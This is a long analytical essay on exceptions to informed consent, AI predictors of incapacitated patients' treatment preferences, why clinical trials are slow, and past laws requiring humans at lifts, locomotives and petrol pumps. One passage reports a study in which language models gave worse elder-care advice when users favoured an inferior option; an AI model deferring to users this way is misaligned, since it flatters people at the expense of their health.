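In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg gave their verdict on 23 people, most of them doctors, charged with crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Nazi doctors had held prisoners in freezing water and infected them with typhus. The judges set out ten principles for experiments on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*, which begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, be free of force and deceit, and know the nature, duration and purpose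 of the experiment. Read literally, this forbids research on young children and unconscious patients.

The Nuremberg Code required consent without exception, but many researchers ignored it. Until 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, without telling them what they had or giving them penicillin. The scandal led Congress to set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report.

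Doctors' own rules were more flexible from the start. The World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki let a guardian consent for someone who legally could not. The latest revision, the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), holds researchers to the same principles during public health emergencies. It also makes them responsible for protecting participants who have consented, so consent is necessary but not sufficient.

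In the United States, the Common Rule has governed most federally funded research on people since 1991. It requires consent but has always let an ethics committee waive it for some studies that carry minimal risk. The FDA, which regulates trials of drugs and medical devices, had no such waiver in its own rules until 2023.

### Patients who cannot answer

Someone whose heart has just stopped cannot agree to join a trial, and doctors may have only minutes to find a relative. By the 1990s researchers were complaining that the consent rules made good studies of emergency care difficult or impossible. In FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the agency allowed such studies to go ahead without consent under these main conditions:

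- The patient's life is in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- The patient's condition makes consent impossible, and no legal representative is available.
- Animal tests and other earlier studies suggest that the treatment could directly benefit the patient, and the risks are reasonable given the alternatives.
- Researchers consult the communities that the patients will come from, and publish the plan beforehand and the results afterwards.
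- A committee monitors the data as the trial proceeds.
- A family member can object if there is time. The patient or family hears about the study as soon as possible and can leave it.

The FDA received about 90 comments on its proposal, and 16 of them opposed it. Some opponents cited Nazi experiments and American radiation experiments, and complained that people who objected to such research had no way to avoid it. The agency replied that hospitals could offer bracelets recording a refusal, and that doctors already treat unconscious patients without asking. The second reply is only partly convincing, because ordinary emergency treatment is not also an experiment, though the difference is small where nobody knows whether the ordinary treatment works.

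The Indian Health Service, which provides care to Native Americans, supported the rule but pointed out that researchers may fail to get consent either because a family has no telephone or because it distrusts research and would refuse. A waiver is fair only in the first case. If 30 per cent of one community and 5 per cent of another would refuse a trial, a waiver enrols people against their will at six times the rate in the first community.

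The FDA agreed, and said it would not consider a rule that waived consent where people would refuse if asked. The 1996 exception therefore applies only to people who cannot answer a request for consent.

### Studies with minimal risk

The second exception does apply to competent adults, but only where a study can hardly harm them. Risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. Under FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), an ethics committee can waive consent, or leave out parts of it, if it finds and documents that:

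- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver;
- if the study uses private information or biological samples that identify people, researchers could not practicably use them in a form that doesn't;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare; and
- the subjects or their representatives will receive further relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

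These criteria match those in the Common Rule, which gained the criterion about identifiable material in 2017. Congress authorised the FDA's waiver rule in December 2016, and it took effect in January 2024. Researchers could use such waivers earlier, because the FDA announced in July 2017 that it would not object to them. The FDA expects the rule to make possible some studies that would not otherwise happen, but could not estimate their value.

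Neither of these exceptions to informed consent would cover a first trial of a new drug or vaccine. The volunteers for pEVAC-PS, the Cambridge vaccine, for example, were awake, healthy and exposed to unknown side effects.

### Stored samples and data

People whose blood, tissue or medical records are stored for research can't know what someone will want to study in ten years. Many biobanks, which store such samples, therefore ask for broad consent, in which donors agree once to certain kinds of future research without hearing about each study. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule made this an official option for identifiable samples and data.

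Broad consent falls short of the Nuremberg standard, since a donor cannot know the nature, duration or purpose of a study that nobody has designed yet. But it covers only the use of material researchers already have, and they still need the donor's agreement before taking more blood or trying a treatment. Under the revised rule, if someone has declined broad consent, an ethics committee cannot later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable material.

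Of the exceptions to informed consent, those for data probably help AI research most. For example, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested how language models respond when patients say what they want from treatment. The study started with 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The researchers removed identifying details, and an ethics committee waived consent. Software reduced the notes to 22 case descriptions, and the first experiment used three of them. Although it is awkward that a study about listening to patients used their notes without asking them, contacting all the patients for the sake of three cases would have been disproportionate.

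### Predicting what a patient would choose

Software could also answer for patients who cannot decide for themselves. Doctors now usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who tries to choose as the patient would have. Surrogates find this stressful, and a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that they predicted patients' choices correctly only about 68 per cent of the time.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program that would predict a patient's choice from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that a choice based on someone's age and religion does not respect that person's own values. In response, Rid, Wendler and others proposed the P4, a version based on the individual's own data, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024).

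*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model could predict a patient's treatment preferences. While still well, a person permits the use of some of their emails, health records or social media posts, or gives an interview about their medical values. Developers then fine-tune the model on this material. If the person later loses the ability to decide, doctors and relatives describe the situation to the model, and it predicts which treatment fits the person's values. It might also point to evidence, such as an old email about a friend's father who could not speak after a stroke. The relatives and doctors still make the decision and remain responsible for it.

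Nobody has yet built and formally tested the full system. The first machine-learning prototype, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy reached up to 70.6 per cent, about as good as a human surrogate's. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports 70.5 per cent for GPT-4. In one of Cheng's experiments, accuracy rose from 53 per cent when the model was given five of a patient's earlier answers to 64 per cent when it was given ten, and then levelled off.

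A better score in a small test would be only weak evidence that a program outperforms human surrogates. Suppose a new prototype averaged 80 per cent accuracy with 12 patients, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between patients. Its true average could be anywhere from about 70 to 90 per cent. Rare but terrible errors, such as predicting that someone would refuse life support when they wanted it, are even harder to rule out. If the program made no such error with any of the 12, it could still make one with more than a fifth of patients in general. The 68 per cent for human surrogates also comes from different patients and questions, so a fair comparison would need the same patients' surrogates to answer the same questions.

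Accuracy can also be a misleading measure. If 80 per cent of patients would decline a treatment, a program that always predicted refusal would be right 80 per cent of the time but wrong about every patient who wanted it. Digital twins face this problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared twins with a method that gives everyone the average answer. Relative to how accurately people repeat their own answers, the average answer scored 92.6 per cent and the twins 89.0 per cent. Predicting the average answer would be least useful for people with unusual wishes, who have most to lose when somebody else decides for them.

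### Whether the patient's own words would be enough

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) fails whatever data it has. If the patient's messages contain clear evidence of their wishes, relatives would be better off reading the messages, because fine-tuning discards when the patient wrote something, to whom, and whether they were joking. If the messages contain no clear evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population but may still sound like the patient.

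Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who belonged for years to a church that condemned withdrawing life support. She recently told a friend she was having doubts, but hid them from her family. A fine-tuned model would probably repeat the view she had expressed most often. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search Alice's messages and show her relatives the relevant ones word for word, with dates and sources. This would expose more of her private life, perhaps including the doubts she had hidden from her family.

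The search tool seems better for a case like Alice's, but the dilemma leaves out evidence that is informative only when combined. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave models 20 of a person's moral choices and asked them to predict others. Language models hardly improved after seeing the examples, but a small neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted about 82 per cent of that person's other decisions when a choice was required. A relative reading the 20 choices one by one might not have been able to predict those decisions. So personal data can support a prediction that no single message contains, though showing the data to a language model may not produce it.

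### Predicting a choice is not making it

Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that even perfect predictions would not respect a patient's autonomy, because that takes more than giving them the right treatment. Patients exercise autonomy by deciding, so a patient who can't decide has no present autonomy to respect. Annoni still sees value in the software, because it could honour a patient's identity and ease the burden on relatives.

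He also warns that if matching a patient's values were enough to respect their autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo on the reasonable assumption that the patient would approve.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that this does not follow, because a competent patient's current decision takes priority over any prediction. They regard autonomy as a matter of degree and argue that, when nobody can ask the patient, following the patient's known values respects their former autonomy more than relying on other people's view of what is best for them. They add that Annoni's strict standard would also count against broad consent and emergency treatment, which most bioethicists accept. According to Marchegiani, Annoni answers that a preference counts only if the patient expressed it through a specific act of self-determination,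 such as writing an advance directive (instructions for future care).

Annoni is right that a prediction isn't consent, but when a patient is unconscious, the alternative is usually someone else's guess about what the patient would want. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how to describe a decision that somebody has to make anyway. Neither would let software overrule a competent adult.

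There is a further reason not to let the P4 decide for conscious patients. Earp and colleagues want it to identify the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even where fear would have led the person to choose differently. Their example is a patient who would have refused an injection because of a morbid fear of needles. Giving the injection may be kind if the patient is unconscious, but if the patient is conscious, it would mean injecting someone who is refusing it.

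Prediction could become part of genuine consent if the patient reviewed it while still able to make decisions. Earp and colleagues discuss letting the software draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve. That approval would be the kind of self-determination Annoni asks for. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* is moving in a similar direction, as a "patient co-pilot" that helps people work out what matters to them. Researchers could also use a predictor to keep people out of emergency trials they would probably have refused, which would answer part of the Indian Health Service's concern.

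### The work around the decision

Software can also do the explaining, checking and recording involved in consent, while the volunteer still makes the decision. In 2023 the bioethicist Jemima Allen and colleagues suggested that a chatbot could handle many of the consent conversations before surgery that hospitals now assign to junior doctors, who may lack the time or knowledge to do them well.

Part of the consent process already happens without a meeting. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran entirely online, through Google's health app, between November 2025 and May 2026, and all participants gave informed consent electronically. The study tested whether a specially designed AI agent prepares patients for a clinic visit better than an ordinary chatbot, a task related to explaining a trial's risks. It does not establish that patients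 understand those risks better when software explains them, which a trial of AI-assisted consent would have to measure.

The software might agree with people too readily. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) found that models gave worse advice on the care of older people when the user favoured an inferior option, whether the user was the patient or a caregiver. Someone already inclined to join a risky trial especially needs a clear explanation of the risks, so developers would have to test for this weakness before letting a model explain such a trial.

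Software would speed up trials only modestly, since consent took up so little of the RECOVERY trial's time. It would mainly save labour. A half-hour conversation with each of the roughly 30,000 volunteers in Moderna's main trial, for example, would take 15,000 hours, or about nine people's work for a year.

Low-cost conversations with AI might even narrow one of the exceptions to informed consent. An ethics committee can waive consent for a minimal-risk study only if the study would be impracticable otherwise. Researchers will find it harder to show this once software can contact 100,000 patients and answer their questions.

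### Exceptions around a firm centre

The consent requirement has weakened on paper since 1947, when it was an absolute rule, because it now has a list of exceptions. In practice, it is stronger in the United States than it was when the Public Health Service could deceive sick men for decades. The civilian exceptions cover people who are unable to consent, studies that pose little risk, and material that researchers already hold. None of them lets an investigator give a risky experimental drug to a competent adult who has not agreed to take it. The requirement therefore seems to have gained limited exceptions while keeping its core, rather than steadily eroding.

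The military is the main departure from this pattern. FDA rules allow the President to waive consent for certain military operations, even if the soldiers are able to decide for themselves. Under an earlier form of this exception, American troops in the Gulf War of 1991 took pyridostigmine, a drug meant to protect them from nerve gas. So a government can set consent aside when it thinks the stakes are high enough, although this exception has stayed confined to the armed forces.

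Researchers won the civilian exceptions to informed consent largely by arguing that asking for consent was impossible or impracticable. They could not make that argument if AI produced many more drugs to test, because healthy volunteers can be asked in half an hour. They could argue only that too few people say yes, and the FDA ruled out waiving consent for that reason in 1996. Drug developers are more likely to look for additional volunteers or move trials to countries with weaker rules.

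## How far human stages can be widened and how far they can be shortened

Drug developers can raise throughput by finding more volunteers and running more trials at once, but they can do much less to reduce latency, the time each trial takes. Ten times the money might pay for ten times as many cancer trials, but a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow patients for five years.

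### Rounds of testing

A new treatment usually goes through several rounds of testing, and investigators use the results of each round to design the next. With k rounds, the time from the start of recruitment to the final decision is:

Total time = k × (recruitment + follow-up + decision)

Suppose a drug needs three rounds, each with 12 months of recruitment, 24 months of follow-up and 6 months for the decision. Follow-up here begins when the last participant joins, and the decision includes analysing the results and getting permission to go on. Each row of the table includes the improvements in the rows above it.

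| Improvement | Calculation | Total in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × (12 + 24 + 6) | 126 |
| Recruitment and decisions ten times faster | 3 × (1.2 + 24 + 0.6) | 77.4 |
| One round in place of three | 1 × (1.2 + 24 + 0.6) | 25.8 |
| Follow-up cut to 6 months | 1 × (1.2 + 6 + 0.6) | 7.8 |

Faster recruitment and decisions would require ten times as many suitable people to come forward each month and officials to decide in about 18 days. Follow-up would then take 93 per cent of the remaining time, so making everything else instant would save only another 5.4 months. Replacing three rounds with one assumes that investigators can choose the right drug, dose and patients in advance, which they now learn from the early rounds. Shortening follow-up assumes that there is a reliable surrogate endpoint, an early measure used in place of the real outcome, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer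 survival.

Made separately, cutting the number of rounds would save 84 months, using the surrogate endpoint 54, and speeding up recruitment and decisions 48.6. Companies are already using AI to speed up recruitment and decisions. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) reports Formation Bio's claim that it can save up to half of a trial's time on tasks such as recruiting patients and preparing regulatory filings. The company does not use AI to shorten the time patients spend taking the drug. In the example, recruitment and decisions take 18 of every 42 months, so even eliminating them would save only 43 per cent. Saving half is possible only if treatment and follow-up take up no more than half of the trial.

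### When waiting limits the rate of progress

Long trials can delay progress without slowing it permanently. Suppose companies start 100 unrelated trials every year and each takes ten years. No results arrive for the first ten years, but after that 100 arrive every year. If companies double the number of trials they start each year, the number of results doubles ten years later.

Latency limits the rate of progress when each generation of a treatment builds on the previous one. Suppose every generation is 20 per cent better than the one before, and developers cannot start a new generation until the previous one has finished testing. At 126 months per generation, treatments improve by about 1.8 per cent a year. At 25.8 months they improve by about 9 per cent a year, and at 7.8 months by about 32 per cent.

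Developers can partly make up for slow generations by testing more candidates in each one and keeping the best, as in Besiroglu's suggestion of launching a hundred rocket designs at once. But the returns fall quickly. If the quality of candidates follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A hundred times as many trials would only about double the improvement per generation, and developers could get nearly the same benefit by halving the time each generation takes.

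### RECOVERY and the 28-day wait

RECOVERY, the British trial of COVID-19 treatments, recruited quickly partly because its investigators made enrolment simple. According to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, they followed the example of ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s that kept the work of enrolling each patient to a minimum so that busy hospitals could take part. On 8 June 2020 RECOVERY's steering committee stopped recruiting for the steroid dexamethasone because it judged that enough patients had enrolled. By then the investigators had assigned 2,104 people to the drug, according to the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020).

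Recruitment could have been faster still. Hospitals enrolled only about 15 per cent of eligible patients, with rates ranging from 3 to 80 per cent. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* estimates that at 50 per cent, the trial would have reached its target by 1 April and could have announced its results on 9 April instead of 16 June, which would have saved about 2,880 lives.

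The estimate leaves out the time needed for follow-up. It adds only the eight days that passed between the end of recruitment and the announcement in the real trial, which were enough because most patients had joined at least four weeks earlier. But the trial measured deaths within 28 days, and a patient who joined on 1 April would not have reached that point until 29 April. Unless the investigators had settled for a shorter follow-up, the results would have come in early May, about six weeks sooner than they did instead of ten. Fewer lives would then have been saved than estimated, because the estimate counts patients admitted from 9 April onwards.

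*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* proposes employing 352 research nurses, two at each hospital, for about £14 million a year in salaries. If each conversation took an hour, they could recruit all 11,303 patients in 8.5 working days. However, British hospitals had admitted only about 25,000 COVID-19 patients by 1 April, so with that many nurses, the spread of the disease would have limited how fast patients could be recruited.

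Blagden, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents*, give four reasons why the COVID-19 treatment trials went so fast. Recruitment was shorter because huge numbers of patients became available at once and hospitals moved staff into research. Most of the drugs were already in use for other diseases, so investigators could skip early rounds of safety testing. The outcome was visible within 28 days. Blagden and colleagues consider all four untypical of cancer trials. A cancer charity with more money could easily change only one of them, the number of research staff.

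### Waiting for cases and side effects

Investigators in the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial had to wait until enough participants had caught COVID-19 and enough time had passed to check for side effects. The main phase began on 27 July 2020, according to Pfizer's *About Our Landmark Trial*. Of the 36,621 participants in the analysis, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill by mid-November, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020).

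More volunteers could have shortened the wait for cases. Twice as many would produce the same number of cases in about half the time, so widening a trial that counts events also shortens it.

More volunteers could not have shortened the wait for side effects. The FDA wanted a median follow-up of at least two months after the second dose, because side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks and because protection might fade quickly. The doses were three weeks apart, so half the participants had to be at least about 81 days past their first injection. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, 116 days after the main phase began. Even if everyone had joined on the first day, the company could have applied only about five weeks sooner.

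Amodei argues that regulators should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months rather than nine. Under the FDA's rule, the main phase alone would have taken longer than two months. Approving them that quickly would have required the FDA to accept less evidence about side effects and lasting protection.

Money did save time in other ways. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* credits the speed of vaccine development partly to earlier research on related viruses and partly to companies that expanded manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. A company normally waits for trial results before building a factory, to avoid wasting money. If someone else covers that risk, the two steps can overlap. Investigators cannot overlap two trials if they need the results of the first to design the second.

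### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Researchers can deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed using healthy adults, perhaps aged 20 to 45, who had never had the virus but were likely to catch it anyway. If half became infected, about 320 unvaccinated volunteers would produce as many cases within weeks as the roughly 18,000 people in the placebo group of Pfizer's analysis.

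Such studies need preparation, however, because investigators must first find a dose that infects most unvaccinated volunteers without making them sicker than a natural infection would. The British government commissioned this work in early 2020, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that the first of 36 volunteers started on 6 March 2021. Britain had authorised Pfizer's vaccine three months earlier.

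By then, people without immunity were becoming harder to find. In a second study, investigators gave the virus to 36 volunteers who already had antibodies. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* reports that none developed a sustained infection, even at 10,000 times the lowest dose. A vaccine trial cannot show a benefit if the unvaccinated volunteers don't become infected either.

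Deliberate infection therefore saves the most time when researchers have prepared the method before they need it, as they have for influenza, which they have studied this way since the 1930s. They would still need large safety trials, because a few hundred young, healthy volunteers cannot reveal rare side effects or show how well a vaccine protects older people.

### Surrogate endpoints

For slow diseases, a surrogate endpoint could save years. Ruxandra Teslo's 2026 article for Asimov Press, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, gives the example of osteoporosis. To show that a drug prevents fractures, companies typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Bone density changes sooner and is easier to measure, but the effort to get it accepted as a surrogate took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding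 and a slow regulatory process rather than the science. Once regulators accept a surrogate, any company can use it, so this delay occurs only once.

Surrogates can also mislead. In a 1990 trial by Lawrence Riggs and colleagues, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35 per cent over four years. But the women who took it had no fewer spinal fractures than those on placebo, and about three times as many fractures elsewhere.

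The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found a deadlier error. Doctors had been giving certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. Two of the drugs improved this surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. In the main results, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

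AI could help find better surrogates by comparing early measurements with later outcomes across many past trials. It could also make bad surrogates more dangerous. Software that searches a million molecules for the one that most increases bone density may find one that does not make bones stronger. Amodei suggests that the most important requirement for extending human lifespan may be measures of ageing that remain accurate after developers start aiming at them.

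A regulator can approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint and require the company to keep following patients. Patients then get the drug years earlier, but some may take a useless or harmful one in the meantime. If developers build the next generation of drugs on the same surrogate, they may also repeat the mistake several times before anyone discovers it.

### The supply of participants

Trials already struggle to recruit enough people. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that of 388 publicly funded British trials between 1997 and 2020, a third needed more time and a fifth lowered their recruitment target. A large increase in new drugs would make the shortage worse.

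How far investigators can increase recruitment depends on the disease. PANORAMIC, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments outside hospital, let people enrol themselves online and recruited more than 25,000 in five months, according to Blagden and colleagues. For a rare disease, the number of patients limits recruitment. Suppose a country has 2,000 patients with some condition and 15 per cent of them join trials, the same share as in RECOVERY. Those 300 participants are enough for one 300-person trial at a time. If half the patients joined, the country could run three such trials at once, and even if all of them joined, it could run only six.

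Investigators can also use participants more efficiently. Ten separate trials, each with 500 treated patients and 500 controls, need 10,000 people, but one trial that compares all ten drugs with the same 500 controls needs 5,500. RECOVERY shared its controls, and simulated control groups might reduce the number further. Only about 10 per cent of drugs that enter human trials succeed, according to Teslo. If AI raised that to 20 per cent by improving the drugs that enter trials, the same number of volunteers could yield twice as many working drugs.

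### Whether better drugs make trials faster

Teslo's article responds to Amodei's February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Teslo quotes Amodei as predicting that clinical trials will take one year. In the transcript, Patel supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than usual "but not infinitely fast". However, in his 2024 essay Amodei treats a total delay of about a year per drug as compatible with his forecast, so Teslo's criticism is still relevant.

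Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. The main evidence is osteoporosis, which has an unusually good animal model. Large final-stage trials for the disease succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet those trials still take years, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

But a trial's chance of success and its speed are partly linked. A company that is confident in a drug can build the factory early and may need fewer rounds of testing. If the drug has a larger effect, investigators also have to wait for fewer events. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 250 fractures to show reliably that a drug prevents a third of fractures, but only about 16 to show that it prevents 80 per cent. So although today's osteoporosis drugs often succeed, their record doesn't show how long a trial of a far more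 effective drug would take.

Regulators would still want to know about side effects, and some benefits take years to appear even with a good drug. Amodei expects each drug to need "a few tries". Three one-year trials would fit within the 5 to 10 years in which he expects AI to transform medicine, but three trials with three to five years of follow-up each would take 9 to 15 years, even with instant recruitment. His forecast is therefore more plausible for infections and fast-growing cancers than for osteoporosis or ageing.

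The design of new drugs may also depend on slow trials. Teslo points out that AI models need data from people to predict how drugs will act in them, so the models can improve only as fast as trials produce those data. Most of this learning comes from small early trials, which are fairly quick. The large final trials delay a drug's use more than they slow the discovery of the next one.

However, long trials can discourage companies from developing drugs. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA had accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92 per cent of blood cancer approvals but only about half of those for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 per cent. If AI speeds up drug design but not trials, Teslo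 expects investment to shift towards diseases whose outcomes appear quickly.

In the interview, Amodei worries more about the approval system, which he expects to "get jammed up" as AI produces more drugs. This limit on throughput would also increase latency. The FDA approves about 50 drugs a year, according to Perrigo. If it could review only 50 a year but received 100, then after five years 250 drugs would be waiting, and a new one would wait another five years for review. More reviewers, or software that did part of their work, could remove that queue without shortening any trial.

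### Political procedures

Governments can also often make more political decisions in the same time by adding people. An agency with more staff can write more rules at once, and a court system with more judges can hear more cases. A legislature's capacity is harder to expand because all its members vote on the same bills, so legislatures often leave the details to agencies.

Comment periods, court review and elections add delay. Suppose an American agency takes six months to draft a rule, gives the public two months to comment, revises the rule for four months and then defends it in court for 18. AI that did all the drafting and revising instantly would cut the total from 30 months to 20. Software could sort a million comments in an afternoon, but people would still need time to notice the proposal, discuss it and respond. More time could be saved in the court case, since much of it may be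 spent preparing documents and waiting for a judge.

Comment periods account for little of the longest delays, such as the seven years the FDA took to issue its rule on waiving consent in minimal-risk studies. The agency let researchers use such waivers long before the rule took effect. Such temporary permission can shorten a political stage, just as early approval based on a surrogate endpoint shortens a medical one, and it carries a similar risk of having to reverse a decision people already rely on.

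Elections are the hardest to speed up. Voters can settle many questions on one day, but if they vote every four years, they have only five chances in 20 years to judge a government by its results. They also cannot judge a policy by its effects until those effects appear. If each reform depends on how voters judged the last one, the electoral calendar limits the rate of progress as well as delaying the first result.

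A political deadline can also create pressure to cut a necessary wait. In October 2020 the FDA published its requirement for two months of follow-up, which made it unlikely to authorise any vaccine before the American presidential election (CBS News, *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*). Krause and Gruber (2020), both FDA officials, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence in a vaccine would depend partly on how long investigators had followed the volunteers. If they were right, an earlier decision might have led more people to refuse the vaccine, which would have lost some of the time saved.

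The decision was quick once the evidence was ready. Outside advisers met on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The FDA completed its review the next day, 21 days after Pfizer applied. Amodei hopes that warnings about AI will persuade lawmakers to act with similar urgency. But officials moved quickly in 2020 partly by putting COVID-19 ahead of other work. If AI produced a hundred urgent products at once, they could decide on all of them that quickly only with far more staff or less thorough checks.

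## What became of past rules that a human must do the task

If a required human step holds up work that machines could finish, the people harmed by the delay have a reason to remove that step. This was true long before AI. Laws, union contracts and habit have kept people working in lifts, locomotives and cockpits for anywhere from a decade or two to most of a century after engineers had built machines that could do the job.

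### Lifts, locomotives and cockpits

Early lifts needed an operator to control the car and stop it level with the floor. Engineers solved the levelling problem in the early 1920s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Some busy buildings then installed dual controls, so an operator could run the lift at rush hour and passengers could run it at quiet times. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* dates the modern operatorless lift to around 1953. New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 by 1963, according to a 1963 news report on the website Real Time 1960s.

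Owners kept some operators on partly because passengers felt safer with them. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes the operators' role in building confidence in the new machines. The 1963 report mentions young women who waited for a group to join rather than board an empty lift, although the police had no figures showing more crime. Some new buildings put television cameras in the lifts.

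The law did little to hold back automatic lifts. New York's 1911 building code limited lifts to 700 feet a minute because human operators could not manage higher speeds, according to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*. Engineers campaigned in the late 1920s to show that automatic lifts were safe at higher speeds, and the city changed the rule. A local code on eCode360, a website of municipal laws, requires a "competent operator" of "industrious habits" in every passenger lift except fully automatic ones, so installing an automatic lift removes the requirement for an operator.

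Locomotive firemen kept their jobs longer because they had a contract. A fireman shovelled coal and maintained steam pressure. Diesel locomotives, which spread on American railways from the 1930s, have no fire to tend, but a 1937 agreement between the railways and the firemen's union kept a fireman on most of them. The union argued that a second person watching the track made trains safer, and the railways replied that they were paying people to do nothing. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railways abolish about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. A 1972 agreement let the remaining jobs lapse as the people in them retired or moved on.

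Airlines had a similar argument about flight engineers, who watched the engines and fuel on large aircraft while two pilots flew. By the mid-1960s manufacturers were selling jets that two pilots could handle. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, still wanted a third crew member for safety, and some airlines flew the Boeing 737 with three people in a cockpit designed for two. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that safety did not justify a third person on the new jets, and the union accepted the finding.

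### The same petrol rule in two states

Oregon and New Jersey are a useful pair, because they had nearly the same rule and only one of them relaxed it. Self-service petrol stations date from 1947, when one opened in Los Angeles, according to Family Tree Magazine's *History of Gas Stations*. New Jersey banned them in 1949 and Oregon in 1951. They were not unusual at first, since fire codes still prohibited self-service in most of the United States in 1964, according to NACS's *Happy Birthday, Self-Serve Gas* (2018). By 2018 drivers could serve themselves in the other 48 states. (Self-service is not pure automation, because the customer takes over part of the attendant's work.)

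Oregon's legislators originally banned self-serve gas because they worried about fires and attendants' jobs, according to OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023). The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *2015 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2015) later listed 17 official reasons for the ban, including slippery ground in the state's wet weather, the cost of full service for disabled drivers elsewhere, toxic fumes, and youth unemployment.

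The experience of other states made the fire argument look weak. OPB cites an estimate of more than 4,000 fires a year at American petrol stations, causing an average of three deaths. Close to half of the fires don't involve vehicles. Americans fill their tanks roughly ten billion times a year, so the risk to any one driver is tiny. But this evidence had been available for decades, and Oregon's voters rejected self-service in 1982, long after it had become common elsewhere.

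Oregon relaxed its ban on self-service petrol as stations found it harder to hire attendants. Legislators let drivers in small counties serve themselves at night in 2015, and removed the time limit for small counties in eastern Oregon in 2017 (Brennan, 2023, *HB 2426 -5 Staff Measure Summary*). Rural stations had struggled to hire enough staff, according to Convenience Store News, and the labour shortage after the pandemic spread the problem to the rest of the state. The legislature then approved self-service statewide, by 47 votes to 10 in the House and 16 to 9 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 4 August 2023, and Selsky (2023), in *‘It’s about time’*, reported that Oregonians could pump their own petrol for the first time in 72 years.

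Even then, Oregon kept part of the requirement. A station may make no more than half its pumps self-service, and it must charge the same price at self-service and attended pumps. AI might also reduce the pressure that worker shortages put on such rules. If software and robots leave more people looking for work, stations will find attendants more easily, and legislators may be more eager to protect the jobs.

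New Jersey has kept its full ban on self-service gas. The reasons given in the New Jersey Legislature's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) date from 1989 and concern fire, fumes, crime and fairness to poorer and disabled drivers. Today's defenders also cite jobs, which are not among those reasons. Craig Coughlin, the Assembly speaker, refused to hold a vote on self-service and predicted the loss of "thousands and thousands of jobs", according to Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*. The New Jersey State AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, makes the same case in *Corporate Greed Comes to Your Local Gas Station*, while admitting that few if any attendants belong to a union. WHYY's *Sweeney clashes with lobbyists on self-service gas pumps in NJ* reported that a lobbying group that had fought self-service for three decades had switched sides,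 but the law has not changed.

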